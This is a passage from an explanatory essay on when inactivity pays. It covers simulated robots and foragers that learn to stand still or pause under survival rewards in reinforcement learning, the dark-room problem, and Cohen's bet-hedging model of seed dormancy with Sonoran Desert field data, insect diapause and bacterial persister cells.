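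The result for a bonus of 0 seems to contradict Mania and colleagues, whose robots learned to walk once the bonus was gone. But the two experiments differed in several ways. The Walker2D experiment used a different physics simulator, a discount factor of 0.99, and TD3, an algorithm that trains one neural network to act and another to predict future rewards. Neither experiment shows which difference mattered. Together they imply that no single bonus size is safe for every robot and algorithm, and that a bonus can be necessary for learning an active behaviour as well as an obstacle to it.

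### When standing is easy to learn

How a policy controls the motors also affects how likely it is to settle on standing. In most benchmark tasks, the policy sets the torque, or turning force, at each joint. Many robots and animated characters use position targets instead. The policy chooses an angle for each joint, and a simple controller calculates the torque:

torque = −k₁ × (current angle − target angle) − k₂ × (speed of rotation).

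The term with k₁ acts like a spring that pulls the joint towards its target, and the term with k₂ damps the motion. Because the controller corrects small wobbles, a policy can stand by sending the same targets forever, whereas a policy that sets torques has to make those corrections itself.

*Learning to Locomote* found that robots with position targets were more prone to local optima for this reason, and the effect was strongest in Walker2D. A constant output is one of the simplest things a neural network can learn, and here it earned the full survival bonus.

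The remedy for Walker2D was to vary its starting posture. Walker2D normally starts each episode with every joint angle within 0.1 of zero. For the first 180,000 steps of training, its starting joint angles were instead drawn from a range 30% as wide as each joint's full range. Once the robot had mastered a basic gait, training returned to the usual starting posture. The other robots kept their usual starts and explored with twice as much random variation in their actions as in the torque experiments.

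A likely explanation is that one fixed set of targets cannot keep a robot from falling when it starts in many different postures, so a constant output no longer earns the bonus reliably. Tests on torque-controlled Walker2D robots show how much the starting posture can matter. Policies trained only on the usual starts scored 2,459 from those starts but 644 from a wider range. Policies trained on the wider range scored 2,359 there. But wider starts also make the problem harder to learn. With the full range of joint angles, even policies trained on that range scored only 585.

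Weak motors can also trap a robot in a local optimum. In experiments by Farzad Abdolhosseini that the paper describes, lower torque limits made this more likely, and below a certain limit the robots did not learn to walk at all. One workaround is to allow large torques early in training and lower the limit once the robot can walk.

### Humanoids that walk despite the bonus

These standing robots date from 2018 and 2020. Designers still use survival bonuses, and recent humanoids trained with them walk. *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025) uses a deliberately short reward function, while many others have more than 20 terms. Its main terms reward the robot for matching a commanded speed and direction, and another rewards it on every step for not having fallen. This reward function was enough to produce robust walking over rough terrain and under external pushes, on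 two humanoid models and with three learning algorithms, including a faster relative of TD3.

A reward function can combine the survival bonus with a much larger penalty for falling. *RuN* (2025), a method for training a humanoid to walk naturally, gives a weight of 1 to staying alive and −200 to termination. One fall therefore cancels out 200 steps of survival bonus, and the robot also loses the bonuses it would have earned later. The method still produced a walking robot, although by the reasoning above such a large penalty should strongly discourage movement early in training.

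Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *HuMBLE*, also give their robots a constant reward for every step survived. They say this is meant to discourage "premature termination" and keep the total reward positive, which keeps an agent from gaining by ending its episode early. Their three humanoids walk, sidestep and turn on command, and one, a Unitree G1, speeds up from a walk to a sprint.

Several features of the training discourage standing still. The robot first learns to copy recorded human movement. Its reward falls with the square of its error, so standing while the recorded person strides ahead can greatly reduce the reward. A second policy then learns to reproduce those movements without seeing the recording. The robot practises following arbitrary speed commands only after that, when it can already walk, so it doesn't have to get through the early falls that stopped the random search.

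For comparison, Zhang and colleagues also trained humanoids without any human movement data to copy, and these robots still learned to walk. Their training used the survival term, a reward for following speed commands and many penalties for clumsy movement. It gradually widened the range of commanded speeds as the robot got better at following them. The G1 robot also needed an extra input signal to help the policy stand still, instead of stepping in place, when the commanded speed was zero.

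None of these studies removes or enlarges the survival bonus to measure its effect, so they cannot show that the bonus is harmless. They are counterexamples to the stronger claim that a survival bonus will produce a stationary robot. A robot earns much more by following a command to walk than by standing still, and current training methods seem able to find the walking policy.

A bonus can also fail because it is badly calibrated. *PhySA* (2026), a study of smoother humanoid movement, copied a rule from the simulated Humanoid that gives the bonus only while the body is at least 1.1 metres high. The G1 robot stands 0.793 metres high by the same measure, so it could never earn the bonus and received a penalty of 10 on every step. In a task where a fall ends the episode, a penalty like that would reward falling as soon as possible. Lowering the threshold to 0.610 metres, in proportion to the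 robot's height, raised the rate at which it earned the bonus from zero to 94.1%.

### Staying alive without a reward for it

An agent can learn to survive even when its reward is unrelated to survival or penalises it. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns only from a fixed set of recorded experience and cannot try actions itself. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning and Implicit Human Bias in Data*, trained a simulated one-legged hopper on such recordings with the true rewards replaced in one of three ways: by zeros, by random numbers between 0 and 1, or by their negatives. The hopper's real task was to move forward as fast as possible without falling.

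The resulting policies often did much better at the real task than the policy that had produced the data, and sometimes better than policies trained on the true reward. They also kept the hopper upright for longer. Li and colleagues found similar effects with five offline algorithms on dozens of datasets. The results with negated rewards are the most surprising, because an agent that maximised those rewards should avoid hopping forward well and, if the true rewards were mostly positive, should also fall quickly to stop the negative ones from accumulating.

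Their explanation starts from pessimism. An offline agent cannot check what happens in situations that its data do not cover, so most offline algorithms assume the worst about them, for example by lowering the estimated value of actions that are rare in the data. An agent trained in this way avoids actions that may eventually lead it outside the data. Li and colleagues call this tendency a survival instinct, and they prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves a constrained problem:

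maximise the total labelled reward, subject to never visiting a state and action that are missing from the data.

If all the rewards are zero, every policy that meets the constraint scores equally well, and the data alone determine what the agent does. The agent's behaviour is still useful if the data have what Li and colleagues call a positive bias, meaning that any policy that stays within the data and does well on the wrong reward also does well on the true one. Recordings often have this bias because people stop a trial when it goes badly, so the long recordings show mostly good behaviour and the states that would follow a fall are missing.

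In a small grid world, the agent should reach a key, worth +1, and avoid lava, worth −1. Recordings stopped early if the agent touched lava, while an agent that reached the key could stay there until the end of the episode. A pessimistic algorithm trained on these data treated every recording shorter than a full episode as having the lowest possible return. It therefore preferred the long recordings, which tended to lead towards the key. It reached the key with all three kinds of wrong reward, whereas an agent that imitated the recorded actions did not. Imitation can fail because an action that is common in the data may lead, several steps later, to a place where the data run out.

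Survival in this sense can require activity. The hopper had to keep hopping to stay within its data, and it scored well for moving forward. But the same mechanism should keep an agent still if the data consist mainly of robots standing still, because any movement would lead somewhere unfamiliar. The theorem concerns familiarity, whether the behaviour is active or inactive. It also depends on enough pessimism and on data that include the situations a good policy would meet. Li and colleagues warn that more varied data can make an agent more sensitive to wrong rewards, because more policies then satisfy the constraint.

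### The dark-room problem

Avoiding the unfamiliar is also the basis of a theory of the brain. According to the neuroscientist Karl Friston's free-energy principle, living things act to minimise surprise over the long run. Surprise here means −log p, where p is the probability that the organism's model of the world gives to what it senses. It is zero for an outcome with a probability of 1 and rises as the probability falls.

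Critics of the idea that animals act to minimise surprise objected that an animal could do so by staying in a dark, silent room, where nothing unexpected would happen, yet animals do not generally do this. This objection, known as the dark-room problem, has the same form as the argument that selection for survival time can produce inactive agents, with predictability in place of survival time.

Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012), in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem*, answered that surprise depends on the model an organism already has. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* restates the reply by distinguishing the unpredictability of an animal's states taken by themselves, which a dark room would reduce, from their surprise given the animal's own model. The theory concerns only the second. Evolution has equipped animals to expect food and water, so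 an animal that sat in the dark and starved would be in a state that is very unlikely under its model.

Suppose an animal's model gives a probability of 1% to being hungry in the dark and divides the other 99% equally among ten ordinary situations. With natural logarithms, each step in the dark has a surprise of 4.6, even if every step is identical. A step in any ordinary situation has a surprise of 2.3, although the animal cannot predict which one will come next. If the model stays fixed, the animal should leave the dark room. But if the animal revised its model to match its recent experience, the probability of being in the dark would approach 1 and the surprise of being there would approach zero. The reply therefore depends on the animal keeping some expectations despite its experience.

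It also makes the theory's predictions depend heavily on those expectations. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* points out that a human does not expect to spend long periods in a dark room, although a bat might. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith has renewed the objection, arguing that the dark room's limited appeal shows that there is more to life than reducing surprise. A review of the book *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior* responds that one has to work out what counts as surprising separately for each species and individual. That answers the objection, but if a bat in a cave and a person leaving one both minimise surprise, then the principle cannot predict whether an agent will be active until someone specifies the agent's expectations.

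*The Problems with Prediction* treats the dark room as several related problems: whether so general a theory has any empirical content, whether anyone can specify the environment that an organism's actions should lead it to, and whether the theory can explain why organisms explore. One explanation for exploration is that an agent may seek uncertainty now to have less of it later. Pazem, Krumm and colleagues (2024) built an artificial agent on this principle in *Free Energy Projective Simulation (FEPS)*. It favours actions that both have uncertain outcomes, so that it can improve its model, and are likely to lead to states it prefers. The preferences are a separate part of the design and can include whatever keeps the agent alive.

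### Minimising surprise in an unstable world

A different answer concerns the environment. In *SMiRL*, Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019) trained agents rewarded only for experiencing familiar states. At each step, the agent received log p, where p was the probability of its new state under a model of the states it had visited so far in the episode, and the model was then updated with the new state. The agent started each episode with no fixed expectation of food or light, so it was the kind of learner that should stay in a dark room.

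Berseth and colleagues accept that an agent trained to minimise surprise may find a trivial solution in a static environment. If nothing happens unless the agent acts, doing nothing keeps everything familiar, and a policy that acts at random may do almost as well as a trained one. They therefore chose environments that change by themselves. In Tetris, falling blocks fill the board unless the player arranges them into complete rows, which then disappear. In scenes from the video game Doom, enemies throw fireballs at the agent. A simulated humanoid starts out sliding towards a cliff, or stands on a pedestal while random forces and flying objects hit it.

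In these environments, the agents learned to play Tetris, to avoid or shoot enemies and to keep the humanoid from falling, without any reward for those tasks. They had to act continually to keep their surroundings the same. In Tetris, for example, a board with few blocks stays similar from one moment to the next, whereas a board that fills up keeps producing new patterns.

One of the test environments contains something close to a dark room. Enemies chase the agent through a haunted house, which has a safe room at the far side that they cannot enter. To reach it, the agent has to pass through doors whose positions change in every episode, so it has to accept more surprise at first to have less later. Once there, it has little reason to leave. Berseth and colleagues make the same point with the example of a robot that has to build a shelter before it can have stable conditions in changing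 weather. An agent of this kind may be active only until it has found or made a place where inactivity is safe.

An unstable environment also reverses which agents can be passive. Many reinforcement learning methods reward an agent for finding novelty, to encourage it to explore. In a static world, that agent has to act to see anything new. In an unstable one, it can stay still and see new things as the world changes, while the agent rewarded for avoiding surprise has to act.

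### Foragers that pause before eating

The reply to the dark-room problem relies on hunger to drive an animal out. Sokoloski, Majnik and Berens (2024), in *A computational approach to visual ecology with deep reinforcement learning*, gave simulated foragers this kind of hunger. Each agent moved through a grassy field and saw it through a simulated eye. The agent's satiety, the opposite of hunger, ranged from 0 to 100 and fell at a constant rate, and the agent died when its satiety reached zero. Nourishing objects added between 10 and 50 points, and poisonous ones removed between 5 and 25. The agent could turn, move forward or backward, or stay where it was.

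The agent's reward on each frame of the simulation was its current satiety. Unlike a flat survival bonus, this gave a well-fed agent more than a hungry one. Agents still gained from living longer, because rewards stopped at death. An agent that took no actions lasted 200 frames, or a little under six seconds at normal viewing speed.

Sokoloski and colleagues compared agents with and without an input that reported their own satiety. Some agents in each group had a memory of what they had seen earlier, and others responded only to the current image. The agents with the satiety signal spent more than twice as much time stationary. In recordings, they often stopped in front of food and waited before eating it, but only when they were nearly full.

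Waiting to eat can help an agent survive because satiety cannot exceed 100. An agent at 80 that eats an object worth 50 gains only 20 points and wastes the other 30. If it waits until its satiety falls to 50, it gains all 50. Waiting lowers its reward for the moment but makes the food last longer. New food appeared at a constant rate regardless of what the agent did, and the proportion of poison in the field rose as the agent ate the good food, so waste made survival harder. The satiety signal greatly reduced waste, and the agents with both the signal and a memory lived longest in all four versions of the task.

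The pauses were therefore part of good foraging. The agent had found food and was waiting for the best time to eat it. It was not hiding from anything, and pausing did not save energy as it would in a model where activity uses more energy than rest, because satiety fell at the same rate whether the agent moved or not. A count of motionless frames alone would have made the most successful foragers look the laziest.

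Agents needed more than information about their hunger to know when to pause. Those with a memory but no satiety signal could estimate how full they were from what they had eaten, and their predictions of future reward reflected this estimate. But they wasted more food than agents with neither memory nor signal. The agents wasted the most food in the version where every nourishing object looked like the same red apple, presumably because they could not tell a large meal from a small one.

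When Sokoloski and colleagues gave the agents with memory a smaller network, a few of them learned to take no actions at all and starved after 200 frames. Their inactivity was a failure of learning, and it shortened their lives.

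## Seed dormancy and bet-hedging

Each simulated robot or forager has one body, so at any moment it is either active or at rest. An annual plant dies within a year and continues its line only through its seeds. Because it makes many seeds, its line can be active and dormant at the same time. When winter rain falls on the Sonoran Desert in Arizona, some seeds of a species germinate while others in the same soil stay dormant, even in years that turn out to be excellent for growth.

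*Dormancy and Germination in a Guild of Sonoran Desert Annuals* describes an experiment on how persistent this dormancy is. The experiment exposed seeds of eight species to different combinations of summer temperature and rain, and then to early, middle or late germination-season conditions. Usually fewer than half the seeds germinated, and many living seeds did not respond to any combination.

A seed that stays dormant in a good year misses a chance to leave many offspring. In 1966 the biologist Dan Cohen published a mathematical model that explains why plants might still benefit from keeping some seeds dormant.

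### Cohen's model

Law and Xue (2023), in *Internal cues for optimizing reproduction in a varying environment*, give the model in its simplest form. Each year is good with probability p and bad otherwise, and the seeds cannot tell which is coming. A fixed fraction g of them germinates every year. A seed that germinates leaves Y new seeds in a good year and none in a bad one, and the plant dies either way. A seed that stays dormant is still alive a year later with probability V. The number of seeds therefore changes by a factor of

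gY + (1 − g)V in a good year, and (1 − g)V in a bad year.

Suppose that half of all years are good, Y is 10 and V is 0.9. If 45% of the seeds germinate, 1,000 seeds become 4,995 after a good year or 495 after a bad one. After one year of each kind, in either order, there are about 2,473. Growth by a factor of about 1.57 every year would give the same total, and this constant factor is the geometric mean fitness. The arithmetic mean fitness, the ordinary average of the two yearly factors, is about 2.75. Growth at that rate would give more than 7,500 seeds after two years. The arithmetic mean overstates growth because yearly factors multiply, so a bad year shrinks the whole population, including the seeds added in good years.

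Over a long period, a fraction p of the years will be good, so the average yearly change in the logarithm of the population is

Λ = p log(gY + (1 − g)V) + (1 − p) log((1 − g)V).

The geometric mean fitness is e^Λ, with natural logarithms, and the strategy with the highest Λ eventually outgrows all the others.

The arithmetic mean is still a correct average, but it can be far from what happens to almost every population. If every seed germinates, the population is multiplied by 10 in a good year and by 0 in a bad one, which gives an arithmetic mean of 5. Averaged over all possible histories, one seed has about 9.8 million descendants after ten years. This average comes entirely from the one history in 1,024 in which all ten years are good and the population reaches 10 billion, while the population is extinct in the other 1,023.

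*Non-genetic variability* (Levien, Min and colleagues, 2020) traces this reasoning to Kelly's 1956 analysis of gambling. Suppose a gambler wins 60% of the time, and each win doubles the amount staked. Betting everything each time gives the highest expected wealth, but it is certain to ruin a gambler who keeps playing. Betting 20% of current wealth each time gives the fastest long-run growth.

To find the best germination fraction, differentiate Λ with respect to g and set the result to zero:

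p(Y − V) / (V + g(Y − V)) = (1 − p) / (1 − g).

The left side is the proportional gain in good years from germinating slightly more, weighted by how often good years come. The right side is the matching loss in bad years. Solving for g gives

g = (pY − V) / (Y − V).

In the example, this is 4.1/9.1, or about 0.45.

| Seeds that germinate | Good-year factor | Bad-year factor | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
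|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 10% | 1.81 | 0.81 | 1.31 | 1.21 |
| 45% | 5.00 | 0.50 | 2.75 | 1.57 |
| 70% | 7.27 | 0.27 | 3.77 | 1.40 |
| 90% | 9.09 | 0.09 | 4.59 | 0.90 |
| 100% | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

A population in which every seed germinates has the highest arithmetic mean yearly growth, but it goes extinct in the first bad year. When no seeds germinate, the population shrinks by 10% a year, and it shrinks at almost the same rate when 90% germinate. It grows only when between about 3% and 87% of the seeds germinate.

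The theory therefore predicts partial dormancy. As long as some years are bad, the formula gives a germinating fraction below 1, so some seeds should stay dormant. Some should also germinate whenever pY is greater than V, meaning that a germinating seed leaves more seeds on average than a dormant one. Otherwise complete dormancy is best, which in the example happens when at most 9% of years are good. Even then the population declines, though more slowly, because only a fraction V of the dormant seeds survives each year. Cohen's model ranks strategies by the descendants they leave, and a rule that counted only how long each seed lasted would rank them differently.

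### Two kinds of bet-hedging

Bet-hedging means accepting a lower arithmetic mean fitness in exchange for less variation and a higher geometric mean. Levien and colleagues give an approximation that makes the exchange explicit:

log(geometric mean) ≈ log(arithmetic mean) − variance / (2 × arithmetic mean²).

Here, the variance is of the yearly growth factors, and the approximation works well when they vary little. For 10% germination, it gives a geometric mean of 1.22, close to the true 1.21. For full germination, it gives about 3 when the true value is 0, so it fails for strategies that risk losing everything.

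There are two main ways to reduce the variation: conservative bet-hedging, in which all the offspring follow the same low-risk course, and diversified bet-hedging, in which they follow different courses so that no single kind of year is bad for all of them. *Optimal germination timing in unpredictable environments* (ten Brink, Gremer and Kokko, 2020) presents a model in which both are possible. Some growing seasons start early and others late. A seed that germinates late in the season leaves 5 seeds in either kind of year. One that germinates early leaves 15 if the season starts early, but dies without offspring if it starts late. Suppose 60% of seasons start early and every seed germinates every year.

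| Strategy | Early-starting year | Late-starting year | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All seeds germinate early | 15 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| All seeds germinate late | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 40% early, 60% late | 9 | 3 | 6.6 | 5.8 |

Germinating late every time is conservative bet-hedging, and the mixture is diversified bet-hedging. The mixture does better here, even though its yearly results vary more, because it still benefits from early seasons. Cohen's partial dormancy is also diversified bet-hedging. Seeds with the same genes can behave differently, and chance can determine which of them wait.

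Gianella, Bradford and Guzzon's 2021 review of flowering plants, *Ecological, (epi)genetic and physiological aspects of bet-hedging in angiosperms*, also lists "adaptive coin flipping", in which chance determines which type of offspring a parent makes. Plants can combine it with the other two kinds of bet-hedging.

Both kinds of bet-hedging give up some average reproductive success to reduce risk, so avoiding risk is not always bet-hedging. If only 20% of seasons started early, seeds that germinated early would leave 3 seeds on average and late ones would still leave 5. Germinating late would then be safer and also have the higher arithmetic mean, so it would not be hedging. The same applies to an agent that rests because resting gives it the longest average life, as in the model with constant hazards. To show that a dormant organism is bet-hedging, a biologist has to show that it would have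 done better on average by being more active.

### What weakens dormancy

Changing one or two numbers in Cohen's example shows how much dormancy depends on them. The last two rows extend the model so that a seed that germinates in a bad year leaves 0.3 seeds on average instead of none.

| Change to the example | Best fraction to germinate | Yearly growth factor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 1.57 |
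| 90% of years are good | 89% | 5.73 |
| Good-year yield is 4 | 35% | 1.08 |
| Good-year yield is 100 | 50% | 4.76 |
| Half of dormant seeds die each year | 47% | 1.15 |
| Bad-year yield is 0.3 | 70% | 1.87 |
| Bad-year yield is 0.3 and half of dormant seeds die | 100% | 1.73 |

Reliable good years weaken dormancy the most directly. Crop domestication is a rough parallel. Gianella and colleagues note that it selected against bet-hedging because farmers wanted seeds that germinate quickly and all together. But people also chose which plants to breed, so the better conditions in fields were not the only cause.

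Higher yields also favour germination, but as Y grows, the best fraction of seeds to germinate approaches p and never exceeds it. No yield in the good years, however large, can make up for having no seeds left after a bad one.

In the original model, seed death has surprisingly little effect on the best germination fraction. When half of the dormant seeds die each year instead of a tenth, that fraction rises by only two percentage points, although growth slows a great deal. The population still needs the seed bank, the store of living seeds in the soil, to survive a year in which every seedling fails. Seed death matters much more if seedlings have some success in bad years. Dormancy then helps only if V is above the harmonic mean of the two yields, which is 1/(p/Y + (1 − p)/Y₀), where Y₀ is the bad-year yield. With yields of 10 and 0.3, that threshold is about 0.58, so all seeds should germinate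 if fewer than about 58% of dormant seeds survive a year.

Other traits can partly replace dormancy. A plant that scatters its seeds widely exposes them to different weather or competition, so they are less likely to all fail together. Gianella and colleagues report that dispersal and dormancy often trade off against each other. Some plants make one type of seed that travels far and germinates readily and another that lands nearby and stays dormant. In *Aethionema arabicum*, however, the dormant seeds travel far and the quick-germinating ones stay near the parent.

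One way of spreading risk can reduce the need for another, but not always. In the model by ten Brink and colleagues, dormancy can reduce the need for seeds to germinate late in the season. When 60% of seasons start early, plants whose seeds all germinate each year should have 40% of them germinate early. If only a fifth of the seeds germinate each year, 69% of that fifth should germinate early, because the dormant seeds already insure against a late start. Germinating late, however, increases the need for dormancy, because it lowers the yield in good years. When 40% of years are bad throughout and the rest start early, the best fraction to germinate each year is 57% for plants that germinate early in the season and 51% for those that germinate late.

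### Crowding

In Cohen's model, a seedling leaves the same number of seeds however many others grow beside it. Real seedlings compete for water and space. Cuello, Gremer and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting evolutionarily stable strategies from functional responses of Sonoran Desert annuals*, describe this with the formula

yield per seedling = K / (1 + aN),

where K is the yield without competition, N is the density of seedlings and a measures how strongly they compete. A population under this rule cannot grow forever. As it becomes denser, yields fall until its long-run growth factor is 1.

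Crowding usually favors dormancy, because it reduces the reward for germinating in a good year without making a bad year any safer. Suppose crowding lowers every good-year yield in the worked example from 10 to about 3.2. The best fraction to germinate then falls from 45% to 30%, and even a population that germinates this fraction only just maintains its numbers. The real effect is more complicated, because some good years are more crowded than others. A good year that follows several bad ones may have few seedlings, so seeds that waited until then do especially well.

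The best germination fraction now also depends on what the other plants do. Biologists therefore look for an evolutionarily stable strategy rather than the fraction that makes a population grow fastest. A germination fraction is evolutionarily stable if, when most plants use it, rare plants with a different fraction cannot outgrow them.

Crowding alone would not favour dormancy in this simple model. If every year were the same, a seedling in a stable population would leave at least one seed on average, while a dormant seed would have only a 90% chance of surviving. Competition between siblings can favour dormancy, however, because a plant gains little from seedlings that take water from each other. Dormancy also evolved in simulations by ten Brink and colleagues, even when every year had a period suitable for reproduction. When the first plants to germinate take most of the water or space,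 competition favours germinating early in the season, when the risk of dying is high. Dormancy then spreads that risk over several years.

### The Sonoran Desert record

Researchers have followed winter annuals on Tumamoc Hill in Tucson, Arizona, since 1982. According to Levien and colleagues, the ecologist Lawrence Venable used 22 years of these records to test bet-hedging theory. He compared ten species, whose average germination fractions ranged from roughly 10% to 80%. The fractions were lower in species whose reproductive success varied more from year to year, as the theory predicts. The Desert Laboratory, which runs the site, attributes the variation in reproductive success to differences in growing-season rain and reports that species more sensitive to rain germinate less.

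Such a correlation supports the direction of the prediction but cannot show whether each species germinates the right fraction of its seeds. Gremer, Kimball and Venable (2016), in *Within- and among-year germination in Sonoran Desert winter annuals*, tested the fractions for 12 species, using 32 years of data on plants and 25 years on seeds in the soil. They visited the plots about 7 to 10 days after each autumn and winter rain, mapped every new seedling and followed it until it died. They counted ungerminated seeds in soil samples taken after germination had finished and before the plants dropped new seeds. The average germination fraction ranged from 9% in *Evax multicaulis* to 69% in *Erodium texanum*.

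Gremer and colleagues then used simulations to search for each species' evolutionarily stable strategy. They introduced a rare mutant with one germination strategy into a population with another. The simulation ran for 1,500 years, with each year's conditions drawn at random from the field records. If the mutant had the higher geometric mean growth, its strategy replaced the population's, and the search continued until no mutant could invade.

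The predicted germination fraction was below 100% for all 12 species. Its correlation with the observed fraction was 0.65, so the predictions account for a little over 40% of the variation between species. Predictions of how plants divide germination between early and late in a season were more accurate, with a correlation of 0.89. Real plants also germinated more in years that favoured growth, although they matched those years far less accurately than plants with perfect foresight would. Part of their dormancy is therefore a response to the season and not a fixed hedge.

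The plants often germinated less than the model predicted. Gremer and colleagues suggest that some years lack the conditions seeds need to germinate, or that the species evolved under rarer and more extreme variation than three decades of records contain. Genetic or developmental limits could also prevent a species from reaching the best germination fraction.

For ten of the species, Cuello and colleagues replaced the yearly yields with estimates based on rainfall. Their model calculates the probability that plants reproduce with a given amount of rain, and how many seeds they produce if they do. After a transformation suited to fractions, its predicted germination fractions explained 69% of the variation in the observed ones, but the predictions were again usually too high.

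Among the traits associated with low germination, high seed survival had the largest effect. About 83% of dormant *Evax multicaulis* seeds survive each year, and the species' germination fraction is 9%. For *Monoptilon bellioides*, the figures are 27% and 67%. *Erodium texanum* fits this pattern less well, since its germination fraction is slightly higher than *Monoptilon*'s although its dormant seeds survive at twice the rate. Plants that reproduced more reliably in dry years germinated more, which also agrees with the theory.

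In the third result, species that increased their yield most in wet years germinated less, whereas raising Y in Cohen's formula increases the best fraction of seeds to germinate. This difference may arise because the formula holds the bad-year yield at zero while Y changes. Cuello and colleagues suggest that desert species that do very well in wet years may do worse in dry ones, so a strong response to rain can bring more variation as well as higher yields. With ten species and three traits, the sizes of these effects are uncertain.

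Bet-hedging protects a population much better from variation than from a general decline in conditions. *Weather the storm by spreading your investments* (Ortiz-Ross, 2025) summarises a later study by the same group, which simulated the ten species under predicted future rainfall. All of them became less abundant. Lower average rainfall did more harm than less reliable rainfall, and letting each species switch immediately to its best germination strategy helped only a little. Cohen's model gives a similar result. If the good-year yield in the worked example falls from 10 to 2, the best strategy is to germinate only 9% of the seeds, and the population still shrinks by about 10% a year.

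### A plant that waits too much

Evidence from one Californian annual fits the theory poorly. In *Bet Hedging Is Not Sufficient to Explain Germination Patterns*, Siegmund, Moeller and colleagues (2023) studied 20 populations of *Clarkia xantiana* subspecies *xantiana* in the southern Sierra Nevada. They combined 15 years of seedling, fruit and seed surveys with three years of experiments in which they buried seeds in mesh bags and later counted seedlings and surviving seeds. In every population, fewer than 30% of the seeds germinated.

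For each of 20 populations, Siegmund and colleagues calculated growth with the observed germination fraction and with full germination. Dormancy lowered the arithmetic mean and the variation of growth in all 20, but it raised long-run growth in only seven and had no measurable benefit in the other 13. When they compared the observed fraction with 99% germination instead of 100%, so that one bad year could not wipe out the population, dormancy raised long-run growth in only four.

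They also calculated the germination fraction that would maximise each population's geometric mean growth. This fraction was below 100% in 13 populations, so some dormancy was often useful, but it was commonly two to five times the observed fraction. Populations with higher calculated fractions did not germinate more, and germination had no clear relationship with either seed survival or the variability of reproductive success. The populations differed little in how much they germinated, which makes such relationships harder to detect but does not explain why germination was so low everywhere.

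A 15-year record may be too short to include the worst disasters. A population that fails completely once in fifty years on average has about a 74% chance of no such failure in that time. But a disaster that rare would justify only a small reserve of dormant seeds. With 98% good years and the other numbers from the worked example, the best germination fraction is about 98%, far above the 10% to 30% that Siegmund and colleagues observed.

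Crowding is a more promising explanation, because Siegmund and colleagues left it out of their model and because it can favour dormancy even when disasters are rare. They conclude that explaining germination in this species will require combining bet-hedging with other evolutionary pressures.

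## Diapause and persister cells: when to enter and leave dormancy

Cohen's seeds have no information about the coming year, so their best strategy is to germinate in a fixed proportion. Many organisms have more information. Some enter dormancy before conditions turn bad, in response to a signal that predicts the change. Others respond only after conditions have turned bad. A third group switches at random, whatever the conditions, as Cohen's seeds do.

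### Diapause: switching on a forecast

Diapause is a dormant stage that many insects and other arthropods enter before winter. In temperate and polar regions, most of them time it by day length, according to *Microarrays Reveal Early Transcriptional Events during the Termination of Larval Diapause*, a study of the pitcher-plant mosquito, *Wyeomyia smithii*. Day length depends only on the date and the latitude, so it is a better guide to when winter will start than a cold week in July.

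The critical photoperiod is the day length at which half the insects enter diapause. According to *Induction of diapause and seasonal morphs in butterflies and other insects*, it rises with latitude because winter comes earlier and summer days are longer farther north.

The day length that triggers diapause in the pitcher-plant mosquito has changed within a few decades. *Evolutionary and plastic responses of freshwater invertebrates to climate change* reviews measurements by Bradshaw and Holzapfel, who found that this critical photoperiod fell at 50°N from 15.79 hours in 1972 to 15.19 hours in 1996, delaying diapause by about nine days. The critical photoperiods of the Asian tiger mosquito and a species of water strider shifted by about half an hour over 20 and 11 years, respectively.

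A warming climate is the likely cause, although the three studies differ in how well they establish it. Warming lengthens the growing season but doesn't change day length, so an old threshold sends larvae into diapause while they could still be growing. Day length still gives the date perfectly, but the date now predicts winter less well, and the insects can adjust to that only by evolving a new threshold.

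### Spores: switching after the change

When food runs short, *Bacillus* bacteria can turn into spores, which are tough dormant cells. *Principles of seed banks* (Lennon, den Hollander and colleagues, 2020; the preprint of their 2021 review) estimates that making a working spore takes about eight hours, and at some point in the process the cell can no longer turn back. In those eight hours, a well-fed cell that divides every 20 minutes could divide 24 times and leave more than 10 million descendants.

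A starving cell gives up far less than that by going dormant, since it could not have grown at full speed anyway. The loss becomes serious when food returns soon after the cell has committed to dormancy, so a bacterium that formed a spore at every brief shortage would repeatedly miss chances to grow.

### Persister cells: switching at random

A lethal dose of an antibiotic typically leaves between one in a million and one in a thousand bacteria alive. These survivors, called persister cells, are not resistant mutants, since the same drug kills their descendants as easily as it killed the rest. *Bacterial persistence as a phenotypic switch* (Balaban, Merrin et al., 2004) traced persistence in *Escherichia coli* to differences that existed before the drug was added. Cells switched between normal growth and a persister state with reduced growth. The standard explanation is that a few cells go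 dormant by chance and survive because most antibiotics have little effect on bacteria that are not growing.

Such a hedge slows growth very little. *Population Dynamics of Bacterial Persistence* shows that, in a steadily growing population, the share of persisters depends on the balance between growth and one-way switching into the persister state. If normal cells grow at rate μ and switch at rate a, and persisters hardly grow and seldom wake, the share settles near a/μ. A population with one persister per 100,000 cells grows only about 0.001% more slowly than it would with none. If a drug then kills all the other cells, the persisters need about 17 doublings to restore the population, which takes *E. coli* in a rich medium roughly seven hours.

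Newer experiments show that dormancy explains only some of this survival. The review *Phenotypic heterogeneity in persisters* notes that early single-cell work mostly used a mutant with about 1,000 times the normal number of persisters, because ordinary persisters are hard to find. Umetani, Fujisawa and colleagues (2025), in *Observation of persister cell histories reveals diverse modes of survival*, overcame this problem by filming more than a million ordinary *E. coli* cells in tiny chambers under a membrane. Of about 380,000 cells from a fast-growing culture, six survived six hours of ampicillin and regrew. All six had been dividing beforehand, about as fast as the cells that died. *Survival of ampicillin-treated uropathogenic Escherichia coli is independent of single-cell growth rates* reports that 20 of 24 survivors from a strain that infects the urinary tract had been growing normally.

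Whether the cells that survive an antibiotic were dormant beforehand depends on the history of the culture and the choice of drug. When Umetani and colleagues took cells from a culture that had stopped growing and gave them fresh medium for a few hours, most of those that survived ampicillin came from the minority that had not resumed growth. With ciprofloxacin, every survivor whose past the researchers could trace had been growing. Dormancy left over from a starved culture may be a slow recovery from bad conditions rather than a random event.

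The evidence for chance is better for waking than for entering dormancy. *Resuscitation dynamics reveal persister partitioning after antibiotic treatment* found that the waking times of *E. coli* and *Salmonella* persisters follow an exponential distribution, which is what we would expect if each persister had the same chance of waking in the next minute, however long it had been dormant.

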